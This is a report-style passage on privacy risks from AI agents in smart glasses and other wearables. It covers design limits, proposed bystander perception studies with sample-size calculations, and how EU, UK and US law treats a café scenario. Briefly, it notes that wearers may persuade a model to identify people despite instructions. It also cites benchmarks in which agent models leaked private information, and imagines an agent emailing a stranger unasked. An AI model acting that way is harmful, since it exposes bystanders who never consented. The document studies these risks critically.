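It is easy to instruct a model not to identify people, but a persistent wearer may persuade it to do so anyway. Removing faces from images before the model receives them, as Meta says it does for questions to its assistant, is more reliable because the model has no face to match. Under either approach, the model can still get names from badges, speech and calendars. The VisionClaw researcher who looked up a colleague started from an email, so a ban on recognising faces would not have prevented the lookup.

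A broader ban on searching for private individuals would have blocked that search, but it would also have blocked a landlord check or a harmless search for someone's publications. Refusal rules also limit only the software they are built into. VisionClaw is open source, so its owner can rewrite the instructions, and the Harvard students got names from services separate from Meta's assistant.

Blind wearers would lose a good deal if the agent could not recognise anyone. Letting it recognise a list of friends who have agreed to this would keep most of the benefit. Most of Lee and colleagues' online participants were happy to be named to a blind person they knew.

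Leaving other people out of an agent's memory is harder, because much of what a wearer does involves them. The note "lunch with her on Thursday" is about both the wearer and his friend. A sensible filter might keep the appointment and drop a remark that she sounded tired. It would have to cover logs and summaries as well as notes, and it would need exceptions, such as a doctor's advice to a wearer with dementia.

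Developers have mostly worked on deciding what the wearer will want to keep. Tussa, Heredia and Roy (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Developing a Privacy-Preserving Multimodal Wearable*, describe an ear-worn assistant that does all its processing on the wearer's phone. Even for this device, they were developing software to judge which moments were significant enough to archive, but they mention none to judge whether the people in those moments would mind. Processing on the phone keeps recordings away from a company's reviewers, which would have protected the people in the Nairobi footage, but it doesn't limit what the wearer can do with the recordings.

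Agents that ask before acting usually ask the wearer, who has little to lose from a mistake about someone else. An agent could instead prompt the wearer to ask his friend whether using her work address is all right, which takes one sentence. He never meets Marta, so he couldn't ask her, and a strict rule would forbid the search. The rule should probably apply only when the agent searches for a named person, saves something about them or contacts them. If the agent asked before every tool call, wearers would soon approve without reading, much as Meta expects people to stop noticing a light that always blinks.

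Most of these limits need a model that can tell which disclosures suit a setting. Earlier models did this badly on two text-based tests built on contextual integrity. In ConfAIde (Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 per cent of the situations where people would have withheld it, and ChatGPT in 57 per cent. In PrivacyLens (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2024), models acted as agents for a user, for instance by writing messages. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 per cent of cases and Llama 3 in about 39 per cent, even when instructed to protect privacy.

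The models in PrivacyLens did better when asked directly whether a disclosure was acceptable than when they had a task to finish. This is the more worrying result for wearables, because an agent could know that a pregnancy is private and still mention it while rearranging a meeting. Both tests used models that are several generations old, so today's error rates may be much lower. Neither test gave a model live sound or pictures of the people around a wearer.

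### Sessions with a clear end

An agent that runs only in short sessions stores less information and acts on fewer people. *The Pen* (Tussa and Heredia, 2026) calls this *episodic* assistance and tests it with a later version of the ear-worn device, which looks like a pen behind the ear and contains a camera, microphone and speaker. The wearer puts it on for a task, presses it to take a photo, holds it down to ask a question, and takes it off when the task is done.

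Six people tried the device for 12 to 30 minutes while reading or working at a whiteboard. All of them understood that taking it off ended the session, and doing so relieved any sense that the system was still involved. The start was less clear. One participant felt that a session had begun only after pressing the device, and participants looked for a sound or vibration to confirm the start. Several liked using the device only at chosen moments, though some also wanted it to offer help unprompted, which would require it to sense more of the time. They were uncomfortable using it around other people, who would hear them and might object to a worn camera.

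Bystanders took no part in the study, but taking the device off should be a good signal for them too, because they can see a pen go into a pocket and don't need to learn what it means. But they have to recognise the device, and Tussa and colleagues chose the pen-like shape partly because it was less conspicuous than a protruding camera. People who need their smart glasses to see can't take them off as a signal.

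Future versions may also drop short sessions. The developers chose them because the earlier version's small battery would have run out after about two hours of listening for the wake word. A better battery would remove that reason.

Meta's autocapture feature already works in sessions. The wearer starts a session, and the AI chooses what to photograph or film. According to Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses*, most people get the best results from 15 to 30 minutes, but a session triggered by a Garmin sports device can last up to four hours. The wearer can end it with a spoken command, or by taking off the glasses and closing the hinges. A half-hour limit would still cover the friend's whole lunch, and ending the session does not delete what the agent has saved. To protect her, taking off the glasses would also have to make the agent discard what it had learned about her.

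## Perception studies that would answer the open questions

Studies have not yet tested whether people object more to a wearable that identifies, searches or acts than to one that only records, or whether removing the camera makes an agent easier to accept. Researchers could test both with existing methods, but they would need to combine several. Methods that isolate one function of a device mostly ask people to imagine the device, while those that observe real behaviour usually change many things at once.

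Koelle, Ananthanarayan and Boll (2020), in *Social Acceptability in HCI*, reviewed 69 studies and found no established method for measuring social acceptability. They also found that researchers relied too much on some kinds of study, used weak measures, and seldom connected user research with prototyping. Studies of bystanders lack a common measure too. Some report ratings out of seven, others the odds of refusal or the share of people who would be "very upset", so it is hard to tell whether one group objected more than another.

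### What each method can show

In a scenario survey, people read about a situation and say how they would react. The most useful kind here is the *factorial survey*, in which researchers vary details of the scene and assign the versions at random. If two groups read scenes that differ only in whether the glasses look up names, any difference between their answers comes from that detail or from chance. These surveys are cheap enough to run with thousands of people. But respondents know about the device from the start, and they can only predict what they would do.

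Lee and colleagues, studying cameras for blind wearers, compared people's opinions before and after they learned what the software does. Opinions can also change because people are asked the same question twice. To correct for this, a study could show a control group an equally long video about the battery and the frames, then subtract that group's change in opinion from the change in the group told about the software.

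Staged encounters put a participant in front of someone wearing the device, so researchers can record what people do as well as what they say. This method also has limits. Lee and colleagues' prototype could recognise only five members of their laboratory, so none of the 40 people who walked down the corridor was correctly named by a stranger's device. Koelle, Wallbaum and colleagues (2019), who tested a worn camera with a status screen for bystanders, also point out that people behave differently because they are in a study and that a prototype may not resemble a real product closely enough.

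Diary studies collect people's reactions over several days, soon after they occur. In Pittsburgh, Zhang and colleagues sent people at most six questions a day, paid them 25 cents extra for answering within fifteen minutes, and each evening asked about the reasons for their answers. Their app could also ask participants about an imaginary person wearing smart glasses in the shop where they are standing. Participants could instead log real sightings, but they would log only the glasses they noticed.

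Only a long deployment can show whether people get used to an agent. So far, such studies have heard only from wearers. In *SpeechLess*, for example, one wearer reported that bystanders mistook someone talking to the glasses for a person asking for help, but nobody interviewed the bystanders. A better study would recruit whole households or offices and send a private weekly questionnaire to everyone who lives or works with a wearer. Liu and colleagues were the only participants when they tested VisionClaw in daily life, partly because outsiders would have had to connect their own email, calendars and files. Researchers could avoid this by giving the agent new accounts that contain only messages and appointments between people in the study.

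Public comments, such as those on the Looki, are easy to collect and reveal worries that researchers hadn't thought to ask about. They can't show how common a worry is, because nobody knows who chose not to comment. Researchers can best use them to write survey questions.

### The WEAR scale

*My Device, My Self* (Kelly, 2018) describes the development of the WEAR scale, a tested questionnaire for wearables. Kelly wrote 97 statements and cut them to 14, which people rate on six points from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Eight concern aspirations, such as whether the device would improve the wearer's image, and six concern social fears, such as whether the wearer could seem rude. The viewers who judged the MeMic pendant rated these same statements, so a new study that included them could compare its results with theirs.

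The scale would be a poor main measure for bystanders, however, because only one statement mentions privacy and one other covers whether the wearer could take advantage of people. Someone who gave a device the worst possible score on both and 5 out of 6 on the other twelve would average 4.4, well above the midpoint of 3.5. Kelly also designed the scale for devices that other people can see, which excludes a pendant under a shirt.

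A study should therefore report the privacy statement separately and ask bystanders directly, "How uncomfortable would you be in this seat?" and "Would you allow this if the choice were yours?" Rachel Phinnemore and colleagues' 2023 scale for how creepy people find voice assistants may suit the audio-only versions.

### A worked design

The core of the study would be a factorial survey that crosses four functions with three kinds of sensing. Respondents would read that someone near them is wearing smart glasses. The wording for glasses that use both a camera and a microphone might be as follows.

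| Function | What the respondent reads |
|---|---|
| Record | The glasses store video and sound of you for 30 days |
| Identify | The same, and they tell the wearer your name |
| Search | The same, and they look you up online and read the wearer a summary |
| Act | The same, and they send a message because of what they found |

Other respondents would read the same four descriptions for glasses that use only the microphone or only the camera, which makes twelve versions. Each row adds one function to the row above, so comparing neighbouring rows isolates that function's effect. The 30-day storage period stays the same throughout because people may mind storage more than anything the software does with the recordings. The shorter descriptions need a harmless extra sentence, perhaps about battery life, so that respondents don't judge the longer ones more dangerous because of their length.

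People's reactions to an action probably depend on who benefits from it, so the last row needs two endings. Half of its readers would be told that the agent messages them to say they left a scarf behind, and the other half that it sends an invitation to their work calendar.

Each respondent should see only one of the twelve devices, because people who see all of them will guess the purpose and exaggerate the contrasts. They would rate that device in six scenes, shown in random order. The scenes would be set in a café, a gym and an office, each shown once with a stranger wearing the glasses and once with someone the respondent knows. *{Access|Use|Sustain|_}-ability* (2026) gives the example of a phone call that is unacceptable at a classical concert but fine in a shopping mall, so a study set in one place can't measure a device's acceptability in general.

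A smaller staged study would measure behaviour. Participants would talk for ten minutes with a staff member, first without the glasses and then with the staff member wearing them, after reading a card that truthfully describes what the glasses do. For half the participants the glasses would only record, and for the rest they would also identify and search. Researchers would measure how far away people sit, whether they move, how soon they end the conversation, and whether they ask the wearer to take the glasses off. To measure whether people speak less freely, assistants who don't know which card a participant read would count the words and personal details in each transcript and compare the two conversations. The microphone for these transcripts should be in plain view in both conversations, so that it affects them equally.

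### How many people

The number of participants needed depends on how small a difference the study should be able to detect. Researchers measure this as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of individual answers. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the 0.48-point gap between bystanders and wearers is a *d* of about 0.27, because answers had a spread of about 1.8 points. Kelly and Gilbert (2018), in *The Wearer, the Device, and Its Use*, found a much larger effect (*d* = 0.78). People rated a head-worn device as more acceptable when the researchers called it a medical device than when they called the same device a "brain fitness tool". If answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above 78 per cent of the lower group at *d* = 0.78, but above only 62 per cent at *d* = 0.3, where the two groups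 mostly overlap.

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. The 2 accounts for the uncertainty in both averages. Halving *d* quadruples the number of people needed.

| Difference to detect (*d*) | People per group |
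|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.3 | about 175 |
| 0.5 | about 63 |
| 0.78 | about 26 |

Many existing studies are too small by this standard. Lee and colleagues had 90 people in each group when they compared smart glasses with a sports camera, and the differences in discomfort they found convert to a *d* of roughly 0.31 to 0.36. A study with groups of that size would miss a true difference of 0.31 almost half the time.

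The survey would need 2,100 respondents, 175 for each of the twelve versions, to detect a difference of 0.3 between any two versions. Pooling the three kinds of sensing gives 525 people per function, enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 between functions. The researchers should name their main comparisons in advance, because twelve versions allow 66 pairings, and about three of those would look significant by chance even if the versions had no effect on people's answers.

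Testing whether audio's advantage over video shrinks once a device also identifies people takes more respondents, because it compares two differences, each with its own error. With 175 people per version, the study could detect the change only if the advantage shrank by at least about 0.42. Detecting a shrinkage of 0.3 would take about 4,200 respondents in all.

The staged study would be limited to detecting large effects, because detecting *d* = 0.5 takes 126 participants, tested one at a time. Long deployments need even more people, because companions of the same wearer tend to answer alike. If each wearer has five companions whose answers correlate at 0.2, each group needs 1.8 times as many companions, 315 instead of 175, and therefore 63 wearers.

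### Results that would settle the matter

| Hypothesis | Support | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| People object more to identification than to recording | Discomfort is at least 0.2 higher when the glasses also give a name | The plausible range for the difference lies entirely below 0.2 |
| People object to action as such | Both the scarf message and the work invitation rate worse than searching | Only the invitation rates worse, so what matters is whom the action serves |
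| Dropping the camera helps | Audio rates better than video for all four functions | Audio rates better only when the glasses just record, or only with strangers |
| Calm bystanders have accepted the device | Few of them use an effective way to refuse when the researchers offer one | They use it about as often as people who said they objected |

The threshold of 0.2 is a judgement about how large a difference is worth knowing about, and researchers should fix it before they see any data. A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't refute anything by itself, since a small study may have missed the effect. With 525 people per function, a measured difference of zero would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.12 to 0.12, which would be good evidence against any difference as large as 0.2.

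People might say in the survey that they mind searching much more than recording, then talk just as freely in front of both in the staged study. They may care less than they claimed, or they may have kept talking out of politeness. Privately offering everyone the chance to delete their part of the recording afterwards would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Imagined reactions

The evidence on whether surveys predict behaviour is mixed. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers offering apprenticeships, and eight weeks later asked the same employers to judge nearly identical applicants in a survey. The answers from the 480 who completed it did not match how employers had behaved. Excluding respondents who gave flattering answers or made little effort did not improve the match.

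*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared surveys about naturalising immigrants with real decisions. When respondents judged two applicants side by side, the estimated effects were within two percentage points of the real ones on average. Respondents in the wearables survey could therefore make one such choice, between two people wearing different devices, after giving all their ratings.

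Neither study involved bystanders, so the best check is to add the staged study's conversation to the survey as an extra scene. If both studies find the same gap between recording and searching, the survey's results for the other versions become more believable. If they don't, the survey still measures what people think is right, which matters for setting norms even if it predicts behaviour poorly.

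### Who takes part

The 40 sighted participants in Lee and colleagues' corridor study were 19 to 39 years old. Kelly tested the WEAR scale on students aged 18 to 30 at one American university, and over 80 per cent of Wang and colleagues' respondents had a degree. These samples mostly leave out people like the bakery assistant, who meets wearers all day and can't walk away. Researchers should set quotas for age and education, and recruit shop and care workers directly.

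They should also include disabled people as bystanders, not only as wearers. *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022) surveyed visually impaired bystanders about cameras and found that attitudes differed with visual ability. The researchers then grouped respondents by privacy sensitivity and interviewed people from every group, which helps avoid hearing only from the most worried.

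Attitudes may also change as devices become familiar, so studies should survey the same people every six months for at least two years. Each round should also include some new participants, because answering repeatedly may change people's views.

Cultural differences appear even within one country. Kelly and Gilbert surveyed 1,387 Americans and found people in Silicon Valley more accepting of wearables than people in the Midwest. An international study faces a further problem, since people in some places avoid the ends of a rating scale. Comparing the gap between ratings for recording and identifying within each country is safer than comparing countries' average scores.

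### Deceiving people about being identified

The most realistic experiment would have a stranger wear glasses that appear to recognise people who had no warning, but it would also be the hardest to justify. Someone hiding from a violent former partner could be terrified, and an explanation ten minutes later wouldn't undo that. Surveys avoid the problem, and Zhang and colleagues worded their scenarios to sound plausible without deceiving anyone. Lee and colleagues withheld only the fact that someone would be wearing the camera in the corridor.

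A staged study can use real identification without deceiving participants. Participants would supply a photo and write a short profile of themselves, knowing that a wearer might recognise them in the next two weeks. The glasses would search only those profiles, and the encounter would take place in a room with no outsiders. Afterwards, participants could delete everything before any researcher looked at it. The identification software would actually have to be off for the card that describes recording alone.

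Telling people about the face recognition before they sign up would bias the sample, because those who dread it won't take part. The study would then probably underestimate how much bystanders object. Researchers can estimate the bias by surveying everyone they invite and comparing the answers of people who accept the encounter with those of people who decline it.

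## Laws and policy frameworks

Courts and regulators already have to decide which uses of wearable agents are lawful, mostly under laws older than the devices. Whether a use is lawful depends heavily on where the wearer is.

Suppose a man wearing camera glasses with an always-on agent shares a table in a crowded café with a woman he has never met. They chat for ten minutes, and she mentions that she is off work with depression. The agent makes a faceprint from one frame of video, matches it with pictures online and tells him her name. It then saves a note linking her name to what she said. The microphone also picks up two people at the next table discussing a colleague. The café could be in Hamburg, Manchester, Chicago or Los Angeles.

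### Hamburg and the household exemption

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), applies to any information about an identifiable person, so it could cover the video, the faceprint and the note. But it exempts what individuals do as part of a purely personal or household activity. Without this exemption, anyone with an address book or a family album would have to justify keeping it. If the exemption covers the man in the café, the woman has no GDPR rights against him.

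In 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited the exemption for purely personal activities. After several attacks on his house, František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, installed a camera that also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. When someone broke a window, he gave the recording to the police, and one of the suspects challenged its legality. The Court ruled that using a camera that covers even part of a public space is not a purely personal activity, because the camera points outward from its owner's private setting. It added that his interest in protecting his family and property could still make the recording lawful. Recording outside the exemption is therefore not necessarily illegal, but the person doing it has to justify it.

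Ryneš's camera was fixed and ran continuously. Regulators' guidance has long exempted a tourist who films in the street and shows the clips only to friends and family. A 2018 judgment about Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland may be closer to the café case than either of these. Members went from door to door and wrote down the names, religious beliefs and family circumstances of people they didn't know, to help them remember on later visits. The Court held that this was not a household activity, because preaching to strangers goes beyond the private sphere. The man's agent in the café also keeps notes on strangers, but the notes are for his own use and no organisation sent him.

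The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued its *Statement on Smart glasses* in October 2026. Under the statement, the exemption covers a wearer who shares a photo only with a friend or uses the glasses for translation in a private context. It does not cover public posts or professional use, and regulators should interpret it narrowly. These examples do not settle the café case, because the man posts nothing but his agent has looked up a stranger.

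Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a stricter view in a September report on Ray-Ban Meta glasses. According to PPC Land (2026), the report compares a commuter whose assistant can analyse strangers to someone wearing a bodycam. MLex's *Meta AI Glasses use will usually breach EU privacy rules* (2026) summarises the report's position as a general ban on recording anyone except the wearer's close family and friends. Courts may be less strict. The law firm Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* (2026) notes that Hamburg has just ended the automatic blurring of buildings on Google Street View, which German regulators considered legally necessary 15 years ago.

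The man's note of a conversation he took part in resembles a diary entry, so it could well fall within the exemption. The face search is much harder to call private, because it sends a stranger's picture to a company, which compares it with pictures of other people.

### Consent, faceprints and recorded speech

If the exemption doesn't apply, the man needs a legal basis for each step. The first possible basis is consent, which the woman can give only if she knows beforehand what will happen. PPC Land reports that the Hamburg commissioner relied on a 2025 judgment about bodycams at a Swedish transit authority, under which people must learn who is filming and why when their data is collected. People can't learn that from a dim light, so the wearer would have to announce the recording or wear a visible sign. The man could easily do this for someone across the table, but not for everyone in the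 café.

The other possibility is *legitimate interest*. The man would need to have a genuine reason to record, show that recording was necessary for that purpose, and weigh his interest against the woman's rights and reasonable expectations. Because the glasses can record covertly, the commissioner expects this balance to favour the bystander in most everyday situations.

The GDPR has stricter rules for biometric data, meaning data that software derives from someone's body or behaviour and that can identify that person. An ordinary photograph of a bystander's face doesn't count until software processes it in this way. Using a faceprint to identify someone is prohibited unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Health data, such as a bystander's remark about depression, has the same protection.

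German criminal law separately protects what the woman in Hamburg says. Section 201 of the criminal code provides for up to three years in prison for recording someone's privately spoken words without permission, and it has no household exemption. This is probably her firmest protection. An agent that immediately turns speech into text and keeps no audio might not count as making a recording. But the section also punishes using a listening device on words not meant for the listener, which could protect the people at the next table.

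### What the EU AI Act prohibits

The EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, and four of the bans concern faces, voices or emotions.

| Prohibited practice | Whom it could reach in the café |
|---|---|
| Building face databases by scraping the internet or security-camera footage indiscriminately | The company behind the face search |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | The café owner, if he monitored his staff this way |
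| Using biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation | A company that sold the man such a feature |
| Identifying people remotely and in real time in public places for law enforcement | The police |

None of these bans applies to the man, because the Act imposes no duties on individuals who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. This wording resembles the GDPR's exemption for personal activity, but its limits may differ. A company that sold the public a tool for identifying strangers would probably be offering a "high-risk" system, which it could sell if it met the Act's requirements. So the Act doesn't ban the feature most people would worry about in the café, although the GDPR might make it nearly impossible to offer lawfully.

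### Manchester

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, including the household exemption and the special rules for biometric and health data. The EU's AI Act does not apply there. CNIL's *Smart glasses* (2026), a survey of the G7 countries' positions by the French privacy regulator, notes that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) also puts public posting outside the household exemption. British rules on connected devices require a company to get the user's consent before storing or reading information on the device, but not the consent of bystanders.

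One British case suggests that an audio-only device wouldn't be legally safer. In 2021 a county court judge in Oxford ruled on a case in which a man's security cameras and video doorbell had recorded his neighbour. The judge found the sound more troubling than the pictures, because the microphones picked up sound from much further away than the owner needed to deter burglars. County court rulings don't bind other courts, but the same reasoning would apply to a pendant that picks up conversation at the next table.

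Britain has no equivalent of section 201. A person who secretly records a conversation he is taking part in normally commits no crime, so the woman in Manchester would have to rely on data protection law or sue over misuse of private information. The country's first prosecution involving smart glasses was for voyeurism. According to the Workplace Privacy Report, a man pleaded guilty at Warrington Magistrates' Court after using them to record sex with a woman without her consent.

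### Chicago and Los Angeles

American recording laws mostly protect speech. Under *one-party consent*, which is the federal rule, a recording is legal if one participant agrees to it, and that participant can be the person recording. Under *all-party consent*, everyone in the conversation must agree. Collins names California, Illinois and Pennsylvania among the states with this rule.

Federal law lets a wearer record a conversation they take part in. Recording a conversation at the next table, where the wearer is not a participant and nobody has consented, could break federal law even in a state that requires only one party's consent. Next Reality's *HTC Smart Glasses Privacy Features Protect Wearers Only* overlooks this when it describes the federal Wiretap Act as helping bystanders only in the eleven states that require everyone's consent. However, the Act protects only people who can reasonably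 expect that nobody is intercepting their words. Courts would have to decide whether customers in a crowded café can reasonably expect that no device is transcribing them.

California's all-party rule has a similar gap. It covers *confidential* communications, which exclude conversations that the speakers could reasonably expect others to overhear or record. The woman might win if she spoke quietly in a corner and lose if she spoke at a packed shared table, even though the agent's note would be the same. Victims who win can claim $5,000 per violation. California's general privacy law regulates businesses, so it would not apply to the man.

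Illinois prohibits secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) also requires a "private entity" to notify people in writing and get a written release before capturing their voiceprint or a scan of their face geometry. That term includes individuals, and the Act has no exemption for personal use, so the woman in Chicago could try suing the man himself.

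BIPA allows $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, and victims needn't prove any further harm. Since 2024, a person can recover only once from the same defendant for repeated scans. Someone whose glasses made faceprints of 500 strangers in a day could therefore face $500,000 in claims for negligence alone. Judges can award less, and few victims would know they had a claim.

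It is unclear whether a bystander could sue the maker of a wearable under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Next Reality reports that no court has tested whether the law covers faceprints that never leave a device. An Illinois appeals court came close to the question in 2022, when it rejected a claim against Apple over Face ID because the data stayed on phones that their owners controlled. But that data belonged to the phones' owners, whereas a bystander has no control over the device that stores their faceprint.

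| Step in the scene | Hamburg | Manchester | Chicago | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filming her | Usually unlawful, in the regulator's view | Depends on the household exemption | Generally lawful | Generally lawful |
| Matching her face | Needs explicit consent unless the exemption applies | The same | Needs her written release | No comparable law against an individual |
| Recording what she tells him | A crime without permission | Not normally a crime | Illegal if secret and the talk was private | Illegal if the talk was confidential |
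| Recording the next table | Probably a crime | Depends on the exemption | Illegal if secret and the talk was private | Illegal if the talk was confidential |

### Who is responsible for the agent

Suppose the man never asked the agent to search for the woman, and had only told it, months earlier, to help him keep in touch with people he meets. That evening it emails her the address of a depression support group, which horrifies her and surprises him. None of these legal systems treats software as a person who can be liable, so the wearer, the maker or the company that provides the AI must be responsible.

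The GDPR places responsibility on the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Two or more can be joint controllers. A wearer may choose the general purpose while a company decides that the agent will search faces and write emails without asking. The EDPB considers a company a controller when, for example, its AI analyses an image containing other people to answer a wearer's question. The EDPB added in its October announcement that makers and service providers cannot transfer their own obligations to users.

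The Hamburg commissioner would hold wearers responsible too. PPC Land reports that Meta trains AI on Europeans' interactions with its assistant unless they opt out. In the commissioner's view, a wearer who does not opt out loses the household exemption and becomes a joint controller with Meta for any bystander's data used in training, so a wearer's legal position could depend on a setting they have never opened. This is harsh on ordinary customers, but it follows from earlier judgments. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that a company running a Facebook page shared responsibility for Facebook's processing of visitors' data, even though the company never saw that data.

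A wearer who runs their own agent, as VisionClaw's users do, shares the blame with fewer people. The cloud company that processes the audio and images may have its own duties, but only the wearer decided that the agent should send an email.

Fault matters more in the United States. Wiretap laws punish intentional recording, and someone who turns on always-on listening plainly intends to record. They may not intend a face search, but negligence is enough for liability under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Companies also can't easily blame their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answers and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

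A new EU directive holds software developers liable for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damaged property and lost data. A privacy violation alone isn't enough, so a bystander would have a claim only if the violation also caused one of these harms and they could show that the agent was defective.

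In practice, a bystander's biggest problem may be finding out whom to complain about. *Ray-Ban Meta AI Glasses a Hit but Face Privacy Concerns* cites the Austrian privacy group noyb on the difficulty of enforcing rights when the device's owner is unknown. The bystander could ask Meta for her data, but the GDPR doesn't require a company to collect extra information just to identify the people in its files. If Meta did try, it might need to make a faceprint of her.

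### Regulators and lawsuits in 2026

German agencies disagree about whether Ray-Ban Metas are legal to sell. Section 8 of Germany's telecommunications privacy act (TDDDG) bans devices that look like everyday objects and are intended for secret listening or filming. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of this rule against an internet-connected doll called Cayla, but it has not used the rule against the glasses. *Ray-Ban Meta glasses hit with a criminal complaint in Germany* (Notebookcheck, 2026) reports that the agency considers the glasses legal to sell and own as long as they clearly signal recording. Nicolaus (2026), in *Debatte um Smart Glasses*, contrasts this with the Hamburg commissioner's finding that the recording light is not noticeable enough. The commissioner cannot ban sales, so the decision remains with the Federal Network Agency, which considers the light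 adequate.

In August HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, filed a criminal complaint against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers. Soares (2026), in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, reports that HateAid wants a sales ban on one Ray-Ban Meta model. On 24 November the Federation of German Consumer Organisations sued Ray-Ban for not telling buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law. Bergt (2026), in *Smart Glasses*, notes that the federation sees risks beyond those to the people filmed. If the Hamburg commissioner is right, customers who assumed the glasses were legal to use because they were on sale are also at risk.

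The most immediate threat to Meta is in the Netherlands. Soares reports that the Dutch regulator examined six models and on 19 November advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses, for now, for general use. A week later, the groups Offlimits and Consumentenbond asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses, order changes to existing pairs and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the country. The court should rule by 24 December.

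In October, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would loosen the rules on AI training. It would recognise legitimate interest as a legal basis for training and drop an unconditional right to object, so a company could in some circumstances continue despite an objection. This isn't yet law. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers*, reports that, under current rules, the EDPB considers legitimate interest "particularly difficult to demonstrate" for training on bystanders' data. The woman in the café would have even less use for a right to object, since she would first have to discover that Meta had her picture.

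Other governments and institutions have moved more slowly or locally. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have called for a common EU position. LexisNexis reports that California and Louisiana have bills on wearable recording. In its survey, CNIL mentions bans in courtrooms and exam rooms, and links to a report that violators in Philadelphia's courts could face arrest.

### Five approaches to regulation

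Most proposals fit one of five approaches, and none would deal with everything that happens in the café.

| Approach | What it would catch | What it would miss | How to enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory indicators | Filming that the woman might not otherwise notice | The face search, the note and the email | Product regulators test each model before sale |
| Ban on identifying strangers | The face match | The note, and a name the agent hears in conversation | Action against face-search companies; lawsuits by victims |
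| Duties on makers | Face search built into the product; AI training on her picture | Software the wearer installs himself | Fines on a handful of companies |
| Place-based rules | Everything in the café, if the wearer obeys | A search he runs at home from her name | Staff ask wearers to remove the glasses |
| Rules by function | Each step, under its own conditions | Steps that leave no trace | Inspection of logs that agents must keep |

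### Recording lights and rules for places

Pennsylvania's H.B. 2603 is typical of bills that would require smart glasses to show when they are recording. Joe Ciresi, who chairs the House Communications and Technology Committee, introduced it in June 2026. It would apply to all smart glasses made, sold and used in the state, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *Ciresi introduces bill requiring smart glasses to have visible indicator when recording*. According to Tech Newsday's *Pennsylvania bill would require smart glasses to display recording indicators* (2026), the bill would also bar wearers from recording people without their knowledge on a device with a missing or disabled indicator, and would require retailers to explain the state's recording laws to customers.

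Under this wording, a wearer whose light works complies even if the person being filmed never notices it. Pennsylvania already requires everyone's consent to record private conversations, so the bill would add little protection for speech and would mainly affect video. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) lists the bill's referral to Ciresi's committee on 5 June. The legislative session ended on 30 November, so unless the bill passed before then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

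California's SB 1130 would have made it a misdemeanour to use a wearable device to record someone without explicit consent in any part of a business where that person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. According to the Workplace Privacy Report, the penalties were up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,500 per violation. The bill also targeted technology for disabling recording lights, including its sale and purchase, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

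The California Senate voted 30 to 8 for SB 1130 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1130*, 2026), and both chambers eventually passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He found the safeguards too broad but acknowledged the privacy risks (Sataua, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*, 2026). On 30 September, CalMatters still listed the veto as awaiting consideration in the Senate (*SB 1130*, 2026), but California's legislators almost never override a governor.

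SB 1130 might not have helped the woman in the café even if Newsom had signed it. It would clearly have covered a business's toilets and changing rooms, but a judge could easily decide that a customer at a shared table has no reasonable expectation of privacy. A rule that protected her would also apply to someone filming a birthday party there with other customers in the background. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Out, damned spot! Precautionary regulation could threaten the future of wearable AI* raised the conflict with free speech.

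Café owners don't need a new law to set house rules, and the Dutch regulator has urged them to ban smart glasses. A ban works well in courtrooms, where officers already search people at the door. In a café, a waiter would have to recognise the glasses and confront a customer who may need them to see. Soares cites a HateAid study in which 65 per cent of adults could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Local bans could still become common. Hamburg's parliament has called for one on public transport and in swimming pools.

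### Banning the identification of strangers

A ban on identifying strangers would target what many bystanders dislike most, and it would protect them without requiring them to notice anything. Illinois comes close to such a ban by requiring a written release, which nobody can get from a stranger they haven't spoken to.

A wearer needs a large collection of labelled faces to identify strangers, so the law is easiest to enforce against companies that run face-search services. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had scraped billions of pictures from the internet, settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies and individuals in the United States. But when the Dutch regulator fined the company €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview rejected the decision and said it had no office in the EU. A wearer can use a foreign search service just as the Harvard students used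 existing ones.

Public pressure can also work. In *VICTORY*, Quintin and Alajaji (2026) credit it with making Meta remove its NameTag code, although Meta could bring the feature back unless a law prevents it.

A total ban would prevent some legitimate uses, such as a journalist identifying a police officer who hit a protester or a relative searching for a missing person. American courts might also treat collecting public information as free speech, although an Illinois judge rejected that defence from Clearview in 2021.

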